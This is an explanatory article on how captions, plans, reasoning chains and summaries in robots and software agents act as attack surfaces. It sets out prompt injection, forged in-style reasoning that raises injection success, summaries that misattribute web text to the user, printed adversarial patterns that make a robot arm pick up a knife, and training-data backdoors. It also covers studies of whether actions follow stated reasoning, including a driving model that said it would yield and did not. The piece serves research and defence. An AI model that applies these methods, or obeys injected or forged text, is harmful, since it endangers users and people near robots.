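# Captions, plans and summaries as attack surfaces in robots and software agents

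## What are intermediate texts, and why do agents write them?

Many robots and software agents write text for themselves and then act on it. One example is DeepThinkVLA, a robot-control model with 2.9 billion parameters. Given a camera image of a tabletop and the instruction to turn on the stove, it first writes a short paragraph, which *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) prints in full. The paragraph says that the stove is on the table, that its knob has to turn and that the robot arm is nearby, and it ends with "Turn the knob on the stove." The model then computes its next ten movements from the image, the instruction and the paragraph. After those movements, it takes a new image and writes a new paragraph.

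The paragraph is an input, although it looks like a log. When Trinh and colleagues replaced the stove with a cream cheese box in the text but left the instruction unchanged, the arm lifted the box in the run they illustrate.

An *intermediate text* is text that a model in the system writes and a later step of the same system takes as input. The term covers a reply to the user if the system feeds it back in on the next turn, as most chat-based agents do, but not a log file that no later step reads. The *raw input* is the material the model wrote the text from, such as a camera image, the user's instruction, a web page or the full conversation so far.

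DeepThinkVLA is a vision-language-action policy, or VLA. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines a VLA as a single model that maps camera images and language instructions to robot actions. Engineers usually build one by taking a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the internet, and training it further to output motor commands. A plain VLA goes straight from image and instruction to movement, while DeepThinkVLA generates text before it acts.

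In a software agent, the model produces only text, and a program around it, called the *harness*, does everything else. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request to run a command. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back, sometimes hundreds of times in one turn.

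### Four kinds

A *caption* or scene description puts an image into words. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a system for a simulated robot arm. A vision-language model takes an image of the scene and writes down, in a planning notation, where the objects are, how each cube is turned, and what rests on what. A separate language model then plans from those facts.

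A *plan* or subtask states what to do next. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to pack a suitcase for London. The planning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then writes an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", and a second model turns the instruction into movement. Software agents also plan in text. Codex, for example, has a built-in tool that only updates the task plan.

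A *reasoning chain* is the step-by-step text that some models write before they act or answer. The stove paragraph is one.

A *summary* or stored memory records what has happened. The robot in *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running account of its work, such as "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter." At each update, the model reads the old account and the current image, then writes a new account that drops details that are no longer needed, for example by shortening a description of three bowls of different colours to "three bowls".

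Captions, plans and summaries overlap in practice. The stove paragraph, for example, begins as a scene description and ends as a subtask. The three kinds differ in the raw input they condense, which is also what a reader would have to check to find a mistake. A caption condenses an image, a plan condenses an instruction, and a summary condenses the history.

### What the acting step still receives

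Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, a study of attacks on VLAs that reason before they move, write the process as two steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

r ~ P(r | O, I)

a ~ P(a | r, O, I)

Here O is the observation (the camera image and any other sensor readings), I is the user's instruction, r is the intermediate text and a is the action. P is the probability distribution that the trained model computes, the vertical bar means "given", and the tilde means that the model draws one result from that distribution. The model first draws a text given the observation and the instruction, then an action given the text, the observation and the instruction. It writes r one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a wrong object name early on can affect the rest of the text. The same two lines apply to a web or coding agent, where O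 is the pages, files and command outputs and a is a click or a command.

Huang and colleagues sort these robots into two designs. In an *integrated* design, such as DeepThinkVLA, one model writes the text and computes the action. In a *hierarchical* design, a planner writes subtasks and a separate controller carries them out. Gemini Robotics 1.5 combines the two, since its planner sends subtasks to a VLA that can write out its own reasoning before the robot moves.

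The design affects how long a wrong text lasts. DeepThinkVLA rewrites its paragraph every ten simulation steps. A planner is slower and costs more to run than a controller, so the controller keeps working on one subtask until a success detector or a timer returns control to the planner. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting the timer to four to eight seconds, which is long enough for a robot arm to pick up the wrong object.

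More important is what the acting step receives besides the text. In the second line above it still has O and I, so a false sentence has to compete with a true image and a true instruction. Many systems give it less. In the general formula that Hu and colleagues use for hierarchical robots, the controller receives the current image and the subtask, and the user's instruction stays with the planner:

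a ~ P(a | r, O)

If the user asked for an apple but the subtask names a knife, the controller has a knife in view, an instruction to fetch it, and no input that mentions an apple.

The simulated arm with the written scene facts goes further. Its planner receives the facts and a goal in the same notation, and no image, which comes close to

a ~ P(a | r)

If the vision model reports a cube in the wrong place, that planner plans as if the cube were there. A system can describe scenes in words without making its planner rely on the description alone. *TrySee* (2026) presents a robot planner that also describes its camera images in text, but the model that writes the description has the images as input when it judges whether the last step worked.

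Memory falls between these cases, because the raw input is available only for a while. Torne and colleagues' robot keeps up to 54 seconds of camera frames in their experiments, but its tasks last up to fifteen minutes. For anything older, its only record is the written account. A coding agent is likewise left with only a written account when its conversation outgrows the model's context window, the most text the model can process at once, and the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version.

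### Why designers want the text

Agents write intermediate texts mainly because they help with long tasks. Hu and colleagues compared a VLA working alone with the same VLA under a planner, on simulated tabletop tasks with 200 trials each. On short tasks, success was about 70% with or without a simple planner. On long tasks, the VLA succeeded in 25% of trials alone, 41% with the simple planner, and 67% with a carefully tuned one. The tuned planner used information about which objects were touching that only a simulator can supply. On a real robot without that information, it still placed 12 of 15 fruits on the right plate, against 3 of 15 for the VLA alone. Adding a planner changes the whole architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the text. The Gemini Robotics Team come closer to isolating it by switching written thoughts on and off in one model, and they report a sizable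 gain on multi-step tasks. They attribute the gain to splitting a hard translation into two easier ones, first from a long instruction to short steps, then from each step to movement.

The second reason agents write intermediate texts is to save space. Torne and colleagues explain that feeding many minutes of video into a robot's model makes it too slow to control an arm. A sentence can record a finished step in far less space than the frames that show it. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses language for the same reason, and adds that engineers can inspect it and that it gives the controller a stable interface. But the benefit depends on the task. Hu and colleagues found that summaries of the current attempt made no difference or did some harm on tabletops where the camera can see everything that matters.

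Intermediate texts also allow human oversight, because a person can read the text, predict what the robot is about to do, and change it. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in which rewriting a robot's reasoning chain from human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. But a rewrite can only help if the robot's movements depend on the text, and a robot whose movements do will follow a bad rewrite as well as a good one. This makes the text an *attack surface*, a point at which an attacker can influence the system.

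### Three routes of corruption

The simplest way to misdirect an agent is to type a false instruction. This changes I in the notation above, and anyone who reads the instruction can see the change. Attacks on intermediate text change something else and leave I as the user wrote it.

One route is to change O through the raw input. Huang and colleagues designed printed patterns that could pass for a tablecloth and that make a VLA write the attacker's reasoning and then act on it, without any change to the user's request. The attacker must put the pattern in view of the camera, and designing it requires access to the inner workings of the victim model or a similar one. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors of this kind spread, with a misclassified object leading to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action.

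For software agents, this route usually takes the form of *prompt injection*, in which the agent reads material containing hidden instructions and treats them as commands. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and that current defences try to add the distinction on top. A patterned tablecloth works differently, by changing what the model perceives rather than giving it a command. An injected command involves intermediate text when it enters a plan, a summary or a memory before the agent acts, but it can also trigger an action directly.

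*Write access* means that the attacker edits r after the model has written it and before the acting step reads it. Trinh and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the servers that run the model and needs no access to the room or the camera. Both O and I remain correct. How often attackers could get this access depends on the deployment, and their experiments do not try to measure it. An edit to DeepThinkVLA's paragraph lasts ten steps unless the attacker repeats it, whereas an edit to a running memory could carry over, because the model writes each new version from the last.

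The remaining route changes P, the model. An attacker who can slip examples into the training data can plant a *backdoor*, which leaves the model behaving normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular object on the table. *StepTrigger* (2026), which studies backdoors in legged robots, points out that standard validation can miss them because the model behaves normally without the trigger. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training or fine-tuning, from prompt injection, which happens while the system runs. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a pattern in the model's own chain of thought, so nothing in the user's question looks odd.

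Researchers usually score these attacks by *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted. This is stricter than counting task failures, because a robot that drops the apple has failed its user but has not delivered the knife the attacker wanted. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one VLA completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials after just 1% of its training data was poisoned, while still completing 95.2% of its normal tasks. The study measured movements, not any text the model wrote.

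### Why agents trust their own text

Harnesses label text with a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool, which is supposed to determine how much authority the text carries. The model's own messages nominally rank low. Bolin lists the order of priority in OpenAI's interface, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant. Reasoning is a special case because writing out conclusions is useful only if the model acts on them.

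Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far that trust extends. They asked agents running on OpenAI models from 2025 to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a secret file. With the command alone, the attack succeeded 0–2% of the time for every model but one, which reached 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning in the model's own style, the rate rose to 56–70%. In a companion test with harmful chat requests, the quality of the forged argument made little difference. Reasons that made no sense succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible ones. Rewording the forgeries to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument cut success from 61% to 10%.

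Those forgeries came from outside and were labeled as user messages or tool outputs. A corrupted reasoning chain that the model wrote itself would have the right label as well as the right style. Summaries can give a text even more authority. Dabirsiaghi (2026) found in *Compaction Laundering* that some coding agents lose track of who said what when they condense a conversation, so a line from a web page can be attributed to the user. In a hierarchical robot, trust is simpler still because the controller was trained to carry out the subtasks it receives, all of which come from the planner.

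## Do a robot's movements follow its own reasoning text?

When DeepThinkVLA writes "Turn the knob on the stove" and the arm then turns the knob, the sentence may have guided the arm. But the model could also have computed the movement from the camera image and the instruction alone, in which case the sentence matches the movement only because both come from the same inputs. An observer cannot tell these cases apart, but editing the sentence would change the movement only in the first case.

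Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, point out that evaluations of driving models usually grade the written reasoning against reference answers and the planned path against a recorded drive. A model can do well on both even if its path does not depend on its reasoning. To test for that dependence, an experimenter has to replace the text r in P(a | r, O, I) with a different text, keep the observation O and the instruction I the same, and see whether the action a changes. *Coupling* is how much a change in the intermediate text changes the action that follows.

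### The four-condition experiment

Trinh and colleagues ran such an intervention on DeepThinkVLA in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Their main tests use LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks that share one scene containing a stove, a cabinet, a rack, a plate, a bowl, a wine bottle and some cream cheese. The tasks include turning on the stove and putting the wine bottle on the rack. The simulator counts a success when the commanded goal holds, for example when the stove is on. All ten goals are possible in the scene, so the robot can identify the one the user wants only from words.

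The researchers changed those words with an *entity swap*, a program that replaces each object name in a text with another from a fixed list and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied the swap to different texts to create four conditions, with 600 attempts in each.

| Condition | Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success |
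|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | the model's own | 97.3% |
| B | correct | the model's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| C | object names swapped | the model's own, written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| D | object names swapped, exactly as in C | written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The main comparison is between C and D, which share the same false instructions and starting positions. At each step in D, the researchers first ran the model on the correct instruction and the current image, kept the chain it wrote and discarded its actions. They then gave the model that chain with the false instruction, and the robot carried out the resulting actions. The chain was therefore the only input that stated the user's real goal.

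D did 47.8 points better than C (59.3 versus 11.5), so the chain did more than restate what the image shows. Success rose on all ten tasks, which chance alone would produce about once in a thousand experiments. The gains ranged from 10 points for putting the wine bottle on the rack to 86.7 points for turning on the stove.

Even with a correct chain, success stayed 38.0 points below the 97.3% of the clean runs. Before running D, the researchers had written down a prediction of only 5 to 15 points, because they expected the model to get almost all its information about which object to act on from the chain. The false instruction probably kept some influence of its own, but the experiment can't measure how much, because two contradictory texts might disturb the model whatever their content. The 47.8 points are also hard to break down, because D both removes a false chain and supplies a true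 one. Trinh and colleagues note that a run with the false instruction and an empty chain would separate the two effects.

Condition B, in which the image and instruction were correct but the chain was false, is closest to an attack. Task success fell by 20.8 points. That figure reflects failed tasks, not successful attacks, because the simulator checked only the user's goal. The researchers looked at five episodes of the stove task to see what the robot actually did. In three, the swapped chain named something that was not in the scene (a basket, a moka pot, milk), and the robot still turned on the stove. In the other two, including the run described earlier, the chain named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for the cream cheese.

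Most names on the swap list refer to objects that are not in the LIBERO-Goal scene. An attacker who chose a visible object might therefore do more damage than the average suggests, although five episodes are too few to estimate how much more.

### When the scene gives the task away

Before this experiment, Trinh and colleagues had measured how much a swapped reasoning chain hurt performance on all four LIBERO suites, again keeping the instruction correct.

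| Suite | What the words have to supply | Cost of a swapped chain |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | the goal itself, out of ten possible in one scene | 19.3 points |
| Spatial | which of two identical bowls to put on the plate | 6.2 points |
| Long | little, because eight of the nine scenes have only one task | 4.7 points |
| Object | which object to put in the basket | 3.2 points |

The figure for Goal differs slightly from the 20.8 points above because the team later rebuilt its software and measured that suite again.

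Their explanation is that a false chain does the most harm where the robot depends on language to know the goal. In the Spatial suite, the task is always to put a bowl on a plate, so a chain that calls the bowl "milk" contradicts what the model learned from every example. In most Long scenes, the model can identify the task from the scene alone. Although the words in the Object suite have to name the object, each of its ten scenes comes with only one task, so the model could have learned the target from the scene there too.

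This explanation is plausible, but it rests on four numbers. The researchers had planned a stricter test, comparing the effect on each of the forty tasks with the number of similar objects in its scene. They dropped the test when they found that this number did not vary within three of the four suites.

The experiment is also limited to one model and ten main tasks, all in simulation. The edits followed a fixed rule, so it does not show what a skilled attacker could achieve. The procedure also differed between conditions. In A and C, the model wrote its chain and computed its actions in a single call. In B and D, the researchers removed the chain and reinserted it in a second call, which had the side effect of duplicating the markers around it.

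They checked the effect of reinsertion at one moment of one episode. Reinserting the model's own unedited chain changed the first action by at most 0.024, when the largest component of that action was 0.092. They did not run whole episodes this way, so part of the 20.8 points in B could come from reinsertion rather than the false names. Reinsertion could also have changed the size of the gain in D, but it cannot explain why D beat C at all, because a repeated marker contains no information about the goal.

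### Other robots that follow their text

In an earlier experiment, described in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) let a human operator interrupt the robot once per episode and say in plain language what it was getting wrong. ChatGPT then rewrote the robot's chain of reasoning to fit the comment. On the hardest tasks, such as putting a mushroom in a cup or picking up an object unlike any in the training data, this produced the rise from 32% to 80% mentioned earlier. The user's instruction was correct throughout, so their experiment shows that edited text can repair the robot's own mistakes, but not whether it can overrule an instruction.

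Huang and colleagues, whose patterned tablecloth can corrupt a robot's reasoning, first tested how three VLAs behave when their chain of reasoning disagrees with the instruction. One of them, GraspVLA, writes out coordinates instead of sentences, first for a box around the target object and then for the gripper's position. When the researchers hid the instruction and left only the chain and the images, GraspVLA succeeded in 92.6% of trials, against 94.2% normally. They then paired the chain from one task with the instruction from another. The chain might lead to the apple, for instance, while the user asked for the knife. GraspVLA completed the chain's task in 94.2% of trials and the instruction's task in none.

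In the other two models, the reasoning chain and the instruction had roughly equal influence on the robot's movements. MolmoAct writes its reasoning as a path for the gripper, and InstructVLA writes subtasks in words. The researchers scored each movement from −1, if it resembled the path the robot takes when it follows the instruction, to 1, if it resembled the path it takes when it follows the chain. GraspVLA averaged 0.53. MolmoAct and InstructVLA both averaged about 0.05, with scores spread fairly evenly on either side of zero.

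The difference may arise because GraspVLA only picks things up, so once it has a box around an object, the instruction adds no information. The form of the reasoning cannot fully explain the difference, because MolmoAct's path is also a set of positions but does not dominate in the same way.

A plan can matter as much as a reasoning chain. In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a small VLA that writes a plan at the start of each episode and, before each set of eight movements, a short note on the current phase of the task, the state of the gripper and the next action. Replacing the plan with an empty or contradictory one lowered the success rate by 40 to 45 points.

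The robot can store its plan for the whole episode, which halves the resources needed to run the model, but an attacker would then need to edit the plan only once. An empty plan did about as much harm as a contradictory one, so these figures do not show that the robot follows a false plan. The model may just perform badly when its usual plan is missing or strange.

### Evidence against strong coupling

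Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Trinh and colleagues about the same model, DeepThinkVLA. They tested it on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO with changed textures, changed lighting and distracting objects. In 100 episodes, replacing the model's reasoning chain hardly changed its success rate. The robot succeeded in 86% of episodes with its own chain, 89% with a corrected chain and 87% with a chain that misidentified objects. It succeeded in 91% with a chain that stated the reverse of the right action (release instead of grasp, for example), 90% with gibberish and 91% with no chain. With 100 episodes, the experiment could have missed a real effect of up to about ten percentage points.

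The edits changed the robot's gripper commands from those of the original run in 19% to 27% of the edited steps, but the changes did not follow the meaning of the edited text. Gibberish changed the commands more often than reversing the stated action did, and no edit measurably changed how closely the gripper approached its target.

In a larger test of 1,509 episodes, Karnik and colleagues steered the model towards more accurate reasoning text as it wrote. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, which looks more like random disturbance than help.

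They also compared stated intentions with finger movements. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved that way within the next ten steps in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and did not move noticeably in the rest. This measure probably understates the coupling, because the fingers count as not moving if the robot announces a grasp while its gripper is still travelling towards the object. That delay does not explain why the fingers moved the opposite way more often than the stated way.

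Part of the apparent conflict with Trinh and colleagues comes from a difference in test conditions. The instruction was always correct in the LIBERO-Plus tests, so the model could do without its reasoning chain. The large rescue in condition D appeared when the instruction was false, which the LIBERO-Plus tests did not cover. Condition B does conflict with their results, because false object names lowered performance by 20.8 points even though the instruction was correct.

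LIBERO-Plus includes versions of all four suites. Trinh and colleagues found small losses on three of them, but their average loss across the four was about 8 points. The 95% interval for false object claims on LIBERO-Plus runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7, so the two results conflict if the 100 episodes covered the suites evenly.

The edits also differed. Trinh and colleagues renamed every listed object in every chain, while Karnik and colleagues left a chain alone if it made no claim of the relevant kind. Until someone tests both kinds of edit on the same episodes, it remains uncertain how much a false chain lowers this model's performance when the instruction is correct. The drop could be close to zero or around 20 points.

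Driving models show a similar split. Karnik and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5, a model that writes a sentence of reasoning before it plans a path, acts on corrected text. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model wrote that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers replaced that sentence with one about stopping for the arrow, the car slowed down. The average distance between the correct path and the best of the model's six attempts fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

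Steering the model towards accurate text also reduced collisions in simulation, at least in difficult scenes. In 300 scenes that the unsteered model handled badly, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 scenes, it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be due to chance.

Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 and three other driving models and found weak coupling in all of them. They kept each scene fixed and edited the reasoning, for example by negating the decision, copying in a decision from another scene or deleting the text. A model might react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone, so they also had a language model paraphrase the original reasoning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

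effect of an edit = (path change after the edit) − (path change after a paraphrase)

Changing the meaning of the text moved the path only a little compared with blanking the model's cameras.

This does not necessarily contradict the results on Alpamayo 1.5 in hard scenes. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect that is small by comparison might still decide whether a car stops in time. The road and traffic also leave a driver little choice most of the time, so an average over many scenes can hide the few where the text matters.

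### What faithful reasoning would require

Researchers call reasoning *faithful* when it reflects how the model reached its action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from *functional* reasoning, which improves performance. Reasoning can be either one without the other. For example, training a model to write explanations might improve its driving even if the explanations don't affect what it does on the road.

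They define faithfulness by what would happen if someone changed the text. Their driving model writes its chain in three parts: a description of the scene (r₁), a justification for the manoeuvre (r₂) and a short command such as "keep lane" (r₃). For the last part, the definition requires that

P(a | do(r₃ = r′), O, r₁, r₂) = P(a | r₃ = r′)

The term do(r₃ = r′) means that an experimenter replaces the model's command with a new one, r′. The left side is the probability of an action after that edit. The right side does not contain the observation O or the earlier parts of the chain, so the new command alone must determine the action. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the camera shows. An edit to an earlier part must change the action by changing the parts the model writes next.

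DeepThinkVLA falls well short of this definition. With a correct instruction, it turned on the stove in 60% of the episodes in which its reasoning text named another object. That is a failure of faithfulness, but it also protected those episodes from the false text. A robot that met the definition would fully follow every edit to its reasoning text, whether a supervisor or an attacker made it.

Testing whether a model meets the definition of faithfulness requires editing every part of the chain, so the definition is impractical as a training goal. Foutter and colleagues instead train a critic, called Pinocchio, to judge whether the image, the text and the action agree. They acknowledge that agreement is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, since a model can write text consistent with the image and the action without using that text to compute the action.

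The researchers also asked whether better driving goes along with better reasoning. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, one trained on annotated demonstrations and the other trained further with reinforcement learning. For 200 driving scenes, a human annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasoning and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had planned a path closer to an expert's.

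Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is poor evidence of better reasoning. The two were still somewhat related, since steering accuracy improved most reliably in scenes where the reasoning had also improved. This comparison cannot show that the model ignores its reasoning, because nobody edited the text.

In a further test, Foutter and colleagues edited rare hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars into 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 responded appropriately in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its planned path in 15.4%, but the two responses matched in only 4.6%. In one scene it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. The edited images were unlike anything in the model's training data, so the low scores are weak evidence about its ordinary driving. But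 they suggest that the model's text and movement can disagree in the situations where a supervisor would most want to rely on the text.

### What decides the strength of coupling

The simplest factor is whether the part of the model that computes the action can read the text. In *TacitVLA* (2026), a robot model learns to write reasoning during training, but its action component cannot read it, so editing the reasoning cannot change the movement computed at that step. A model can get the same protection by choosing its action before explaining it.

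If the action component can read the reasoning text, how much the text affects the robot's movements depends largely on whether it contains information the robot cannot easily get elsewhere. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows this with driving models that differ only in the task. One task is to choose a navigation command, such as a direction to take, and the other is to plan a path as a series of points for the car to drive through. Replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning that did not fit the scene reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 100% is perfect, from 72.14% to 11.84% on the navigation task. On the path task, the same change increased the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

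The researchers then kept the model's own chain and reversed only the words for directions. The navigation score fell to 16.80%, almost as low as before, while the path error was 1.88 metres. This is probably because a navigation chain contains the answer, so the model only has to copy it. A sentence about turning left does not contain the exact points of a path, so the model still has to use the image to find them.

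This fits the results from LIBERO, where a false reasoning chain did the most harm when the robot could not infer the goal from the image. It also suggests that hierarchical robots are especially vulnerable if their controller never receives the user's instruction.

A model can depend heavily on its reasoning text even when the text does little to improve its performance. The driving model whose navigation collapsed when its chain was false scored 72.14% on navigation with its usual chains and 73.49% when trained without any. Lin and colleagues found that chains did help a weaker version of the model, raising its score from 63.73% to 68.89%. More concise and better organised chains raised the stronger version's score to 73.85%, slightly above its score without chains, but this gain was far smaller than the drop caused by a false chain.

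Training can change how much a model relies on its reasoning text. The researchers measured this reliance by replacing the text with meaningless padding and recording how far the log probability of the correct decision fell. For a navigation model that had always reasoned before deciding, the average fall was 1.81. Assuming natural logarithms, the correct decision was about six times as likely with the reasoning text as with the padding.

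They trained another model to decide first in half of its examples and reason first in the other half. When it had to reason first, the fall was only 0.31, or a factor of about 1.4, and its score was almost unchanged at 71.71%. Padding is a milder test than a false chain of reasoning, and the driving data are private, so other teams cannot easily repeat the experiment. But the result suggests that training a robot to decide without the text can make it much less dependent on the text, even if it still reasons before it acts.

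## How can a camera image or training data corrupt a robot's text?

In those experiments, researchers edited the robot's text directly. An attacker without that access can still change what the model writes, either by putting something in front of its camera or by tampering with the model before the user installs it. Huang and colleagues tried the first method on a real robot arm. They told it to pick up a carrot, with a printed pattern lying on the table. In 5 of the first 15 trials, the arm picked up a knife instead.

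The arm was running GraspVLA, the model that writes a box around its target and a gripper position before the arm moves. When the attack worked, the model wrote a box around the knife instead of the carrot, and the arm moved towards the knife, even though nobody had changed the instruction.

### Designing the pattern

Printed attacks on cameras are older than robots that reason. The survey by Li and colleagues, for example, lists physical attacks from 2018 that were designed to change the label a classifier gave a traffic sign. TRAP, an attack by Huang and colleagues, is designed to change the robot's reasoning chain.

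The researchers first gave the model the attacker's instruction, such as "pick up knife", and recorded the chain it wrote and the movements it made. They then restored the user's instruction and let a program adjust the pattern step by step, so that the model became more likely to write the recorded chain. If O′ is the camera image with the pattern in it and r\* is the recorded chain, the program tries to increase

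P(r\* | O′, I)

The instruction I is still the user's. The program can also try to make the recorded movements, a\*, more likely:

P(a\* | r\*, O′, I)

The program needs access to the model's inner workings to find out which changes to the pattern will help. The attacker also has to know which objects will be on the table, but not where they will be. Huang and colleagues designed each pattern using 25 arrangements of the objects, and the patterns worked almost as well on ten new arrangements (an average success rate of 51.6%, compared with 52.5% on the original 25).

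The attacker also needs a good idea of what the user will ask for. When one pattern had to work for several requests about objects in the scene, it succeeded in only 0.7% of trials on MolmoAct, 6.0% on GraspVLA and 25.0% on InstructVLA. On one task where the attack worked well, rewording the request lowered its success rate only from 72.0% to 70.6% on MolmoAct, but from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA, the only one of the three models that reasons in sentences.

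### Why target the reasoning?

Huang and colleagues compared four kinds of pattern in simulation, on five tasks per model. The table shows attack success rates.

| Pattern | MolmoAct (writes a path) | InstructVLA (writes subtasks) | GraspVLA (writes a box) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Aimed at movements only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Aimed at reasoning only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% | 40.9% |
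| Aimed at both | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% | 52.5% |

Attacks on MolmoAct and GraspVLA worked far better when they targeted the model's reasoning instead of its movements. For GraspVLA, this is probably because the arm follows the box that the model writes around an object. If the model has already written a box around the carrot, a pattern that pushes the arm towards the knife is unlikely to work.

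The 5.5% average comes from one method on three models that all reason before they move, so it does not show that attacks on movements are weak in general. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes another printed attack that directly targets a robot's actions. For one version, the attacker needs only to be able to send the model images and instructions and see what movements it predicts, without access to its inner workings.

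InstructVLA is the exception in the third row. The pattern made it write the attacker's subtask, but the robot then tended to repeat a single movement and rarely completed the task. Huang and colleagues plotted the model's internal states and found that those produced by the reasoning-only pattern were far from the normal ones. The pattern had apparently disrupted the part of the model that moves the arm. A pattern that also targeted the movements kept the internal states closer to normal and raised success from 4.0% to 33.7%.

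MolmoAct and InstructVLA had almost the same score on the coupling test in the previous section, yet the reasoning-only pattern succeeded about half the time on one and almost never on the other. The test would not have predicted this gap. One difference is that the test used clean images, whereas a printed pattern is still in the image when the model computes its movements. The pattern can therefore disturb or help the movements directly, regardless of the text. For the same reason, even the 69.0% on GraspVLA does not prove that the false box alone moved the arm.

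### From simulation to a real table

In the first physical test, Huang and colleagues laid the pattern flat and uncovered on the table. It altered GraspVLA's reasoning at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the arm completed the attacker's task in only 5. With so few trials, the true completion rate could be from about 15% to 58%. The five successes are unlikely to be due to chance, since random noise produced the attacker's result in only 0.3% of simulated trials with GraspVLA.

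The gap between 13 and 5 exists partly because the model writes a new box every few movements, so the pattern has to keep working until the arm has the knife. The arm's movement changes what the cameras see, and the pattern works less well when the view differs too much from the images used to design it. GraspVLA's movements are also partly random. In some failures, the model drew its box around the pattern itself, perhaps because the pattern had picked up some of the knife's texture.

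In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave robot planners false records of the scene. This attack also altered plans more often than it achieved the attacker's final result. A plan that names the wrong object can still fail to produce that result if the robot cannot reach the object or a necessary earlier step has not happened.

Huang and colleagues then tried a more realistic setup, in which a larger pattern served as a tablecloth under the objects. The attack succeeded in 19 of 50 trials with one version of the pattern and in 17 of 50 with another that looked more like an ordinary picture. The difference is too small to show that the disguise weakened the attack.

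The printed cloth worked better than the simulations would suggest. In simulation, covering a tenth of the pattern at its edges reduced the attack's success on GraspVLA to 8.6%, and covering a tenth at the centre reduced it to zero. The cloth's larger size may explain why it kept working. The researchers also corrected the design for the camera's angle and for colour changes from printing and photography. A real attacker would need enough access to the site to measure the angle and the colour changes.

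The attacker may not have the exact model either. Developers often take a public model and train it further on private data, so an attacker could design a pattern on the public version and hope that it transfers. Huang and colleagues tested the opposite direction for MolmoAct. They designed the pattern on a version with further training and tried it on the original, and success fell from 48.1% to 18.4%. For InstructVLA, success fell from 33.1% to 9.2% when the target model also received readings of the robot's own position. Each test stayed within one model family, so neither shows whether a pattern designed for one family would work on another.

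### A correlation between text and movement

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) examines the more general question of whether damage to an image affects a robot's movements through its text. The researchers tested DeepThinkVLA, the model that writes a paragraph before it moves, by adding noise to its camera images. They used the model's inner workings to calculate noise meant to mislead it. The noise slightly changes the whole image, so it tests how sensitive the model is, but an attacker could not print it and leave it on a table.

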